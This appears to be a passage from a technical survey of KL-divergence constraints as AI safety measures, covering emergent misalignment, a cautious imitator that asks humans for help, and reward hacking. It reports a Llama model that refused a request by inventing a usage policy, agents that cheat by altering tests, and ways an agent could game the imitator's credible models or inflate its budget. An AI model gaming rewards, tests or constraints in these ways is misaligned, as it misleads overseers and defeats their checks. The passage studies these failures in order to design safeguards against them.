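Companies that let customers fine-tune a model face a related problem called emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave far outside the subject of those examples. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may recommend self-harm in response to an everyday question. KL regularisation suits this problem because the original model is available as a reference and already behaves fairly safely.

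Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of about 5,400 subtly harmful answers each, with and without a KL penalty (λ = 0.1) towards the original model. An AI judge then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 24 general questions and to new questions on the subject of the training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

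| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Bad security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The KL penalty removed between 90% and 92% of the misaligned answers to general questions. This is encouraging because training measured the divergence only on the harmful examples, yet the benefit carried over to other questions. The rates of misaligned answers were still well above the original model's 0.08%, and each figure comes from a single training run. Mixing in 5% of carefully chosen safe examples gave lower rates than the KL penalty on all four sets.

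On the subject used for training, the penalty reduced misbehaviour by roughly a third to two thirds. Kaczér and colleagues consider this reduction a drawback, though a safety researcher might welcome it, because it suggests that the penalty suppresses new behaviour in general. To test this, they taught models an algebra in which the usual operator symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as without training.

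The penalty did not cause this damage on more realistic tasks. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 87.7% with the penalty and 90.7% without it. The results may differ from those on the altered algebra because the original model was confident in its wrong algebra answers but just had little ability in Faroese, and a KL penalty is largest where the reference model is confident.

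The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that broad misalignment appears after very little further training without the penalty.

Qi and colleagues had earlier applied the restraint mainly to the first five tokens of each reply, where safety training had made most of its changes. Their objective limits how much fine-tuning can alter each token's probability, and they show that it corresponds to KL-regularised reinforcement learning with a separate coefficient for each position. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 88.9% without the restraint, but only to 4.6% with it. The method worked less well against a hidden trigger phrase, reducing compliance from 90.9% to 10.9%. It usually reduced performance on harmless tasks only slightly, though accuracy on school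 mathematics was 37.4% with the restraint and 41.7% without it. Because the method protects the opening tokens, the model remains vulnerable to anyone who can supply them.

Other designs vary when and where the KL penalty applies. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) raises the penalty coefficient when a separate critic predicts harm. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with a strong penalty and lets it decay, to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits while it learns a task. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures KL(original‖fine-tuned) on a separate set of safety prompts. This direction of the KL strongly penalises the loss of the original model's refusals, but only weakly penalises a small chance of outputs the original would never write.

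### KL penalties and reward hacking

Tests with imperfect rewards have given less favourable results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reused Gao and colleagues' gold-standard design, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and smaller language models as judges that set the reward. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, the agent's reward rose while its gold score eventually fell. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

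A policy can also exploit the gold-standard model, so these comparisons may miss some reward hacking. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with reasoning judges and no KL penalty learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate, which the gold-standard model scored highly. On a public benchmark with a different judge, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

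Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a KL penalty keeps the agent where the reward is accurate but also limits how much the agent can learn. They instead penalise steep slopes in the expected reward, on the theory that undeserved rewards tend to be narrow peaks, where a small change in the model changes the expected reward a lot. Their method did better than the KL penalty on summarisation and on mathematics, with rewards from both fixed rules and an AI judge. They also note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, so Cohen and colleagues' 2024 statement that all leading language models are KL-regularised is out of date.

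In theory, a KL penalty can preserve reward hacking that training without it would reduce. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with an automatic checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. The checker gives an accepted wrong answer the same reward as the right one, so the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probabilities for both answers by the same factor. The proportion of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore the same as in the reference policy, whatever the penalty coefficient.

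In the base model, that proportion was about 13%. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced it to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems discouraged that answer. The best policy under a KL penalty would have kept it at about 13%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, training without a penalty could greatly increase its use, by 60 percentage points on average at one learning rate. The best policy under a KL penalty would have avoided that increase.

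*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that once an agent is close to the best policy under a KL penalty, making bad outputs rarer must lower its penalised reward, because any departure from that policy does. Designers who want fewer bad outputs than this policy produces have to change the reward or the reference policy, or train against those outputs directly.

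## A cautious imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, because an ordinary Bayesian imitator keeps some probability on every behaviour it cannot rule out, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that. Their replacement gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the demonstrators gives it. When these models' predictions differ, the resulting probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. They call the new principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An agent held to it avoids actions that people might never take, as far as the imitator can tell, as well as those the imitator has ruled out.

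The imitator predates the proposal. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) to act by itself, with no reward to maximise, in an environment that never resets.

### Which models count as credible

The imitator starts, like the Bayesian mixture, with a list of models and their posterior weights. It ranks them from the heaviest to the lightest, ν₁, ν₂ and so on. Definition 3 in Cohen and colleagues' paper counts the n-th model as credible after history h if

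w(νₙ|h) ≥ α · [ w(ν₁|h) + … + w(νₙ|h) ],

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Definition 4 then gives the pessimistic imitator:

ν_α(a|h) = the minimum of ν(a|h) over all credible models ν.

Suppose a refund request arrives and a clerk can forward it, ask for a receipt or pay at once. Three models of the clerks remain:

| | Posterior weight | Forward | Ask for receipt | Pay at once |
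|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bayesian mixture | | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.2 | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

With α = 0.2, model B is credible because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, but model C is not because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The imitator takes the lower of A's and B's probabilities for each action, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks for help the other 20% of the time. An agent that pays at once has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.13), or about 2 nats, from the mixture, but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator, which gives that action a probability of 0.

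A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. At α = 0.05, model C is also credible. Every action then has zero probability under at least one credible model, so the imitator always asks for help. At most 1/α models can be credible because, when models are ranked by weight, the n-th has at most 1/n of the total weight of the first n.

This imitator behaves differently from the mixture after an unprecedented event. In the earlier refund example, the main model and a second model with 0.1% of the weight agreed completely until the first Portuguese request. With α = 0.0001, both models are credible. The imitator forwards the English requests without help because the models agree, but asks for help with the first Portuguese request because they disagree completely. If a clerk forwards that request, the second model's weight falls to zero and the imitator handles Portuguese requests without help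 from then on.

### Why the budget is at least as strict

Suppose the trusted policy τ is itself one of the credible models. A minimum over a set cannot exceed any member of the set, so

ν_α(a|h) ≤ τ(a|h)

for every action and history. The imitator therefore also gives every sequence of actions at most the probability that τ gives it. The imitator's probability is in the denominator of the KL divergence, so for any agent π,

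KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

By Theorem 4, any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the trusted policy. The theorem avoids the problem with the triangle inequality because it does not infer that KL(π‖τ) is small from two other small divergences. It needs only an inequality between probabilities, which Cohen and colleagues say only their imitator is known to satisfy with high probability.

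The set of credible models only needs to include the true one, whether or not it also includes dangerous ones. If τ never pays at once, the imitator gives that action zero probability, no matter how many other credible models give it a positive probability.

The theorem makes the constraint only as good as one measured against the trusted policy itself. Actions that people never take stay impossible, but an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats might still raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome to 52%.

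### Keeping the true model credible

The true demonstrator policy has to be on the list of models. If it is, and α is less than δ times its prior weight w(τ), it stays credible forever with probability at least 1 − δ (Theorem 3). For example, if w(τ) is 10% and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, α must be below 0.001.

This is because observing the demonstrators rarely lowers the true model's posterior weight by much. Under Bayes' rule, 1/w(τ|h) never rises on average when the actions come from τ. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1-in-c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. In the example, 1/w(τ|h) starts at 10 and must pass 1,000 for the true model to lose its credible status, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 100.

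Designers need to estimate w(τ) to choose α, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they have no general guidance for doing so. Under the Solomonoff prior, a description of the clerks that takes a million bits starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), so α would have to be smaller still. They informally suggest watching the demonstrators for a while and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half of the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the truth. If each wrong model differs from the truth at only one step, the weight rises very slowly. Watching also doesn't help separate models that differ only after an event that hasn't happened yet.

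They also accept that no computer model will match a real person exactly, so in many settings the true policy will not be on the list. They think the imitator would plausibly still be safe if the closest model on the list gave bad events a low probability, but they have not proved this.

Theorem 3 also covers only histories that the trusted policy generated, but Cohen and colleagues define the imitator with weights based on the whole history, which comes to include the agent's own actions. Theorem 4 assumes that the true model remains credible, which an agent might be able to prevent. Suppose model A is true and each of the three models gives the same probabilities at every request. If the agent asks for a receipt eight times in a row, model B gains weight relative to A each time, because B gives that action a probability of 0.4 and A gives it 0.3. After the eighth time, A is no longer credible.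 The imitator is then model B, which gives immediate payment a probability of 0.1. Asking for a receipt eight times and then paying immediately has a total divergence of about 12 nats from the imitator, although the real clerks would never pay immediately.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's original version avoids this because it updates the weights only on actions the demonstrator chose. The argument for Theorem 3 then holds whatever the agent does between those actions. Anyone building a pessimistic reference policy should therefore record who took each action.

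### Probabilities that sum to less than one

KL divergence normally compares two sets of probabilities that each sum to one. Let s be the sum of the pessimistic imitator's probabilities, 0.8 in the example. If the agent always acts, then

KL(π‖ν_α) = KL(π‖ν_α/s) + ln(1/s).

The first term can be zero, but the second is zero only if the credible models agree. At s = 0.8, the second term is 0.22 nats, so an agent with a budget of 10 nats could act in at most 44 such situations, even if it chose its actions in exactly the imitator's proportions. If the models disagree completely, s is zero and the divergence is infinite however the agent acts.

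The extra term discourages the agent from entering situations where the models disagree. Under the ordinary mixture, an unprecedented event gave the agent an opportunity, but here it can leave the agent unable to act without help.

Dividing the probabilities by s so that they sum to one would break Theorem 4. In the example, it would raise the probability of asking for a receipt from 0.3 to 0.375, which is above model A's figure. Actions with zero probability would stay at zero, so the protection against impossible outcomes would remain, but the total divergence from the trusted policy could exceed the budget.

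Cohen and colleagues instead let the agent refuse to act, so its probabilities can also sum to less than one. They suggest scoring any history that ends in a refusal as zero, which encourages the agent to act whenever the constraint allows it. If people are available, the agent should ask them for help whenever it refuses to act.

The formula can then produce negative numbers. If the agent takes every action with half the imitator's probability and refuses otherwise, the sum is 0.4 × ln 0.5, or −0.28 nats. This is almost harmless if a refusal ends the episode, because the total cannot fall below −1/e, or −0.37 nats. But if a human steps in and the episode continues, simply adding up the steps would let the agent increase its budget by asking for help. About 36 such requests would gain it 10 nats to use later. Counting every negative step as zero would prevent this.

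### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that asked about everything would be perfectly safe and useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda therefore prove a limit on asking. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ S, where S = |A| · (24/w(τ) + 12) / α³,

and the sum runs over infinite time. The cube comes from the way the imitator learns. Each answer tends to reduce the disagreement between the credible models, and if the imitator saw an answer at every step, the squares of the disagreement would have a finite sum. It sees one only with probability θₜ, which adds a third factor.

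Because the sum of cubes is finite, the probability of asking tends to zero, but the imitator may never stop asking. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the sum would be finite, and the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 63,000 times in the first billion. In general, the expected number of requests in t steps is at most S^(1/3) · t^(2/3). The average rate is therefore at most (S/t)^(1/3), so guaranteeing a rate ten times lower takes a thousand times as many steps.

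S is enormous even in small problems. With two actions, a prior weight of 10% on the truth and α = 0.001, it is about 500 billion, so the theorem does not constrain the average rate until the imitator has taken about that many steps.

The imitator can do far better than the bound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested it on a made-up travel agency, in which a human recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The list contained about half a million models of how she chooses, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Clients would leave if their recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or in about 4% of the steps in which a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. However,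 the researchers made sure the true model was on the list, and the task stayed the same throughout.

Cohen and colleagues say the theorem is encouraging for their proposal, but it concerns an imitator acting alone. A reward-maximising agent decides for itself when to refuse, and it may seek out situations that an imitator would rarely enter. It could also use its KL budget to act where the imitator would have asked for help. Nobody would then resolve the disagreement, and the next similar situation would be just as uncertain.

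### The bound on dangerous events

An imitator can make an event more likely than it would be under the demonstrator, even if the true model is credible. Suppose model A is true in the example with α = 0.2. The imitator asks for a receipt itself 30% of the time. It also asks the clerk for help 20% of the time, and the clerk chooses the receipt in 30% of those cases. The total is 36%, which is 1.2 times the clerk's own rate. In general, an action's probability at each step is at most 1 + θₜ times its probability under the demonstrator, and these factors multiply over time.

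Let p be the probability of a bad event within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let q be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays credible. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's proof shows that

q · exp( −(t²·S/q)^(1/3) ) ≤ p.

As p falls to zero, so does q, so the imitator never causes an event that is impossible under the demonstrator as long as the true model remains credible. The probability that the true model stops being credible is at most α/w(τ), and the designers must add this to q to get the total risk. The result also assumes that the world responds the same way to an action whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

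The bound is too weak to use for events that are merely rare. With S at 500 billion and 1,000 steps, keeping q below 1% requires p to be below roughly 1 in 10^1,600,000. The authors stress a different advantage. The bound needs no upper limit on how bad an event can be, whereas earlier theory on imitation assumed one. They argue that people keep devastating events very unlikely for good reason, so an imitator should guard much more against a rise in probability from one in a billion to 1% than against a rise from 1% to 2%.

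### Pessimism about the world

A related design has no KL constraint and instead applies the same caution to the agent's beliefs about its environment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reinforcement learning agent that takes its most probable models of the world until they cover a fixed share of its belief, say 95%, and then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. The agent therefore rates a new plan poorly if even one of those models predicts that the plan will go wrong.

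Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it has a mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the mentor takes the next action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance at least approaches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event in a given class. The designers need only specify a class broad enough to include the event they want to avoid.

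Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, which acts to avoid extremely low rewards, also has a mentor. An override gives the mentor control whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with its best mentor tends to zero, while it hands over control less and less often. Their safety result covers events that have a short description and that a program can check for. The reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers such an event before a mentor has done so. Unlike the KL proposal, both designs rely on the agent's predictions of the consequences of its actions.

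### Asking for help without Bayesian inference

All these guarantees assume calculations that nobody can carry out at a useful scale. If the list contains only programs that run in a reasonable time, the pessimistic imitator is computable in principle, but it would still have to weigh an astronomical number of programs. Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with their proposal and call the lack of a practical approximation its biggest limitation.

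*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian inference with a measure of similarity. At each step, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the agent aims to keep the product of these chances across steps close to the mentor's. It never observes the chances, so it can learn only by asking.

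Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and picks the safe action in each at random, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests for help. The agent must guess in at least 90% of the sections, and half of its guesses are wrong. In the proof's construction, with its smoothness constant set to 1, a wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes so many wrong guesses that its chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

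The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues also assume that advice from one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one, with an error at most proportional to the distance between them. Their algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but before taking an action, the agent looks for the nearest situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help again. As runs get longer, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help tend to zero.

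Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward in a world with some states they cannot leave. Without help, such an agent may face two untried actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, with no way to tell them apart. If the agent can ask a mentor for help, its total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of steps. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for worlds with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. The proof distinguishes between the harm of reaching worse situations than the mentor would and the harm of choosing worse actions in those situations.

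The guarantee takes a very long time to become useful when situations have many features. If n numbers describe a situation, the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the total number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, this fraction falls to 1% after 100 million steps for n = 1, but only after 10⁴⁴ steps for n = 10. The agent starts with no data, and the authors expect that giving it an initial set of demonstrations could shorten these times considerably.

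The algorithm also needs to measure distances perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. It calls such detection a major open problem and says the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Two messages to a language model may differ by a single word, such as "not", and require opposite replies, so a useful measure of distance would already have to capture much of their meaning.

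### Ensembles

A more practical approximation is to train several imitators on the same demonstrations and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each action. Theorem 4 would still hold without any imitator being exactly right, provided that for every action in every situation, at least one imitator assigned it no more probability than the trusted policy does.

Ensemble members can easily share a mistake, however. Ten networks with the same architecture and data may all extend the clerks' behaviour to Portuguese requests in the same wrong way, and their agreement would then look like confidence. Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse them where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations of the data. Training more members from different random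 starting points does not provide that argument.

Ordinary language models also give every token a probability above zero, so the lowest probability in an ensemble is above zero. If it is one in a billion for a forbidden action, an agent with a total budget of 20.7 nats could take that action once with certainty. An ensemble can make such an action use more of the budget, but it cannot make the action impossible unless the designers also set very small probabilities to zero, which risks ruling out things people occasionally do.

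Robotics researchers have tried simpler versions for imitation alone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe work by Menda and colleagues, whose imitator was more robust because it handed over to the demonstrator when an ensemble disagreed enough. Zhang and Cho trained a separate predictor of the imitator's errors and asked for help when the predicted error was high. Hoque and colleagues changed the rule so that the imitator, once it has asked, keeps asking until the predicted error is well below the level that triggered the request. This required more answers in total but fewer interruptions, which suits a human supervisor better. These experiments support using disagreement as a signal to ask for help. However, they all took place in settings that restart after a failure, so they do not show that an ensemble can prevent a disaster on the first attempt.

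### The human who answers

In the mathematics, an answer is one more observation, but a person has to provide each one. If an agent handles a million messages a day and asks for help with 1% of them, it will ask 10,000 questions a day. At two minutes each, answering them takes about 330 hours, or more than 40 people working eight-hour days. Copies of an agent can share what they learn from each answer, but new products and new kinds of customer will keep creating unfamiliar situations.

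The person must also give the answer that the trusted policy would give. A tired reviewer who approves whatever the agent proposes follows a different policy from a careful clerk. Cohen and Hutter (2020) raise the related concern that a mentor who watches an agent and intervenes when they see danger may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have carried it out. This is a reason to have the person choose the action instead of approving the agent's choice.

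The theorems in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda and in both Plaut papers also assume that the human answers within the same time step, before anything else happens. This is reasonable for an agent that answers emails, because a customer can usually wait. But a car on a motorway travels about 300 metres in the ten seconds a distracted passenger might need to take over. Braking or continuing during that time is an action, and the trusted drivers may never have taken it in that situation. The KL guarantee does not cover this action, because the agent has formally refused to act.

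Designers can specify a fallback for the waiting period, such as pulling over, but they need separate evidence that the fallback is safe. That evidence is hardest to get in the unfamiliar situations that cause the agent to ask. An agent could ask earlier, while there is still time for an answer, but it would have to predict that it will soon need help. None of these theorems covers such predictions. The proposal is therefore best suited to tasks that the agent can safely pause at any point.

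## How much ability a KL constraint allows

A pessimistic reference policy takes up people's time, because they have to answer its queries. Any KL constraint also limits what the agent can do. Critics object that the method works only until designers want something their demonstrators could not do. If none of the demonstrators can prove a theorem, the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" seems to forbid the agent from proving it.

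The usual reply is that an agent can get extraordinary results by combining ordinary actions. Suppose a club player and a strong chess program would choose the same move in 20 of a game's 40 positions, and in the other 20 the player plays the program's move one time in five. None of these moves would look strange on its own, but the player would make all 40 in only about one game in 95 trillion (5²⁰). An agent that always plays the program's moves has a KL divergence from the player of 20 · ln 5, or about 32 nats.

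With a KL limit of 10 nats, or half a nat for each difficult position, the agent could find the strong move in those positions about 66% of the time instead of 20%. Less than a third of the divergence therefore gives more than half of the improvement. If the demonstrator were the world champion, this agent could be clearly superhuman and still much weaker than the best program.

Cohen and colleagues accept that any KL constraint strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman intelligence achieves. They aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but give no theorem or measurement of how far an agent could surpass its demonstrators. Their aim is therefore best read as a hope, though the arithmetic makes it plausible for some tasks.

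Critics also argue that people can often judge a result in situations where they would not know how to act. A beginner can see that a chess game is won without being able to find the winning moves, and a doctor could confirm that a drug cures malaria without knowing how to design it. A reward based on such judgements may stay accurate far beyond the demonstrators' abilities, where staying close to their behaviour only limits performance. Defenders can answer that if a situation is familiar enough for people to trust the reward, ordinary behaviour probably works there too. That seems right for many office tasks, but not for chess, where the rules determine who won, however strange the moves were.

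The divergence an agent needs also grows with the length of the task. A software agent that writes 100,000 tokens and diverges by 0.001 nats per token diverges by 100 nats in total. That is enough to take one action with certainty even if the reference gives it a probability of one in 10⁴³. A limit on total divergence that is high enough for sustained skill on long tasks therefore rules out very little behaviour.

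### The best of 60,000 attempts

Best-of-n sampling puts a more exact figure on what a budget buys. Rank all the replies the reference might write from worst to best, and let v be the fraction of them that a given reply beats. For a reply from the reference, v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies, its density is n·vⁿ⁻¹. If no two replies tie, the divergence is

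KL = ∫₀¹ n·vⁿ⁻¹ · ln( n·vⁿ⁻¹ ) dv = ln n + (n−1) · E[ln v] = ln n − (n−1)/n,

because the average of ln v under this density is −1/n. The same integral appears in the proofs of *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), where it serves as an upper bound. A language model has a finite number of possible replies, each with some probability of its own, and that can make the true divergence smaller. In the customer-service example, which has only three replies, the best of 118 has a divergence of about 2.3 nats, while the formula gives 3.8.

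The formula gives almost one nat less than the simpler bound of ln n, so a limit of 10 nats allows the best of about 60,000 attempts rather than 22,000. The table assumes that the quality of the reference policy's replies is normally distributed and that the scorer ranks them correctly.

| Attempts, n | KL divergence at most, nats | Average quality of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of including a 1-in-1,000 reply | Chance of including a 1-in-a-million reply |
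|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | over 99.9% | 6% |

This is a lot of ability if the reference is already competent. A writer who wrote 60,000 drafts of every letter and sent the best would outperform any colleague who sent their first draft. But most of the gain comes early. The first 3.6 nats raise quality by 2.5 standard deviations, and the next 6.4 add only 1.8.

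Selection can also make an agent more reliable with little divergence from the reference. If the reference gets each step of a 30-step task right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 4% of the time. An agent that always succeeds needs a divergence of only 30 · ln(1/0.9), or about 3.2 nats. If the reference gets each step right only 10% of the time, the required divergence rises to 69 nats. A limit of a few nats therefore allows an agent to avoid a competent reference's occasional mistakes, but not to master a long task that the reference does poorly.

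Picking the best of many attempts achieves almost nothing when the reference policy almost never succeeds. If the reference solves a problem one time in a billion, 60,000 attempts include a solution about 0.006% of the time. An agent trained with a KL limit of 10 nats could in principle solve it 52% of the time, but it would first have to find a solution during training. With a reward only for complete solutions, it would have nothing to learn from until its first success, which would take about a billion attempts.

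Partial credit can make the search far shorter without changing the divergence. Suppose the solution has ten steps and the reference takes each one time in eight, so it completes all ten about once in a billion attempts. If the agent is rewarded for each correct step, it can learn the first step after a handful of attempts, then the second, and so on. An agent that always solves the problem still diverges from the reference by 10 · ln 8, or about 20.8 nats. A small KL budget can therefore rule out an ability that would be easy to learn, and raising the budget does not help an agent that has no way to find the solution.

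### Rare successes and rare disasters

These figures are the same whether the rare reply is helpful or harmful. The formula for the best policy in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded replies by the same factor. A KL budget that lets an agent reach a solution its demonstrators find one time in 20,000 therefore also lets it reach an equally rewarded harmful act that they commit just as often.

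In this example, the reference policy solves a programming task honestly one time in a million and cheats one time in 10,000 by altering the test that checks its program. The reward is 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing. The table shows the best policy under different conditions.

| Conditions | Honest solution | Cheating | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
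| λ = 0.1, both pass | 0.7% | 68% | 31% |
| λ = 0.05, both pass | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% |
| λ = 0.05, cheating earns 0 | 99.8% | under 0.0001% | 0.2% |
| λ = 0.05, both pass, but the reference cheats only 1 time in 100 million | 98.8% | 1% | 0.2% |

As long as both kinds of reply pass, cheating replies stay 100 times as common as honest ones at every penalty coefficient. A weaker penalty raises the pass rate, but almost all the passing replies are cheats. Developers who look only at the pass rate would conclude that the weaker penalty had made the agent much more able.

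Once the checker catches the cheating, the weaker penalty becomes an advantage, because a coefficient of 0.1 would limit the honest solution to about 2%. Improving the reference has nearly the same effect as improving the checker. Developers might remove examples of cheating from the reference's training data, but they would have to make cheating about 10,000 times rarer to get the result in the last row. The agent's ability then depends on how much rarer the harmful behaviour is than the useful behaviour, and the penalty alone does not change that ratio.

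In some tasks, a cap on the largest probability ratio at each step can allow useful ability while limiting harm. In the chess example, a cap of five would let the agent play the program's move every time, since no move becomes more than five times as likely. If the agent could also take a disastrous action that the player takes one time in a billion, the cap would limit its probability to five in a billion at each move. A budget of 32 nats for the whole game would allow the same standard of chess but would also let the agent take the disastrous action with certainty. The cap gives much less protection if the harm comes from a long series of fairly ordinary steps, because the agent can make each one five times as likely.

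Critics have also suggested comparing the agent with people at several scales, for example by checking whether a summary of a conversation looks as normal as its individual tokens. A summary contains no more evidence than the full text, so the divergence between summaries of the agent's text and summaries of the imitator's cannot exceed the divergence that the budget already limits. The check would add something only if it used a separate model of summaries of human conversations. Such a model might assign a low probability to a teacher saying nothing for a whole lesson. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on the silent teachers.

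### What developers do now

By 2025, training for reasoning had made it inaccurate to say that every leading language model is KL-regularised, although Cohen and colleagues repeated that claim in the abstract of their conference version that year. ByteDance's DAPO (2025) drops the KL term. Nvidia's ProRL (2025) keeps the term but periodically resets the reference to a more recent version of the model. The resets in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training and the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo are further examples.

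Developers want reasoning models to work through long problems in ways the original model rarely would, which can take hundreds of nats of KL divergence. When a program can check the final answer, they also have less need for a KL constraint to guard against errors in the reward. But an automatic check can miss errors in cases it doesn't cover, and a program that tests code can be as easy to exploit as a learned reward model.

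Lambert's textbook still describes the older method of training from human feedback, with a KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the model. This copy is typically an instruction-tuned model, so it has learned to imitate selected good answers rather than everything people write online. That may make it a better reference for politeness or refusals, but it does not make it a trusted policy, because the selected answers provide little information about situations they do not cover.

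### What a reset does to a guarantee

After a reset, the reference policy has itself been trained with reinforcement learning. It no longer imitates anyone, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem about Bayesian imitators does not directly apply to it. People also lose their original reason to trust it, since it may already have learned to exploit the reward.

For an original policy π₀, a first trained policy π₁ that becomes the new reference, and a second trained policy π₂, the divergence from the original is

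KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(π₂‖π₁) + E_π₂[ ln(π₁/π₀) ].

Developers who measure only the divergence from the current reference capture only the first term. The second term resembles the divergence from the previous round, KL(π₁‖π₀), but it averages over replies from π₂ instead of π₁. If the replies that the first round began to favour become common in the second, this average can be many times larger than KL(π₁‖π₀).

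Suppose the original policy takes a harmful action one time in a billion, and each round has a budget of 1 nat. The action's probability can rise to 5.9% in the first round and, after a reset, to about 58% in the second. The policy is then about 11.4 nats from the original: 1 nat from the first term and 10.4 from the second.

An outcome with zero probability under π₀ stays impossible however many times the reference is reset, because each new reference also gives it zero probability. Ordinary language models, however, give every token a nonzero probability. A cap on the largest probability ratio weakens with each reset, because the factors from successive rounds multiply. With a cap of ten per round, the ratio to π₀ can reach a million after six rounds.

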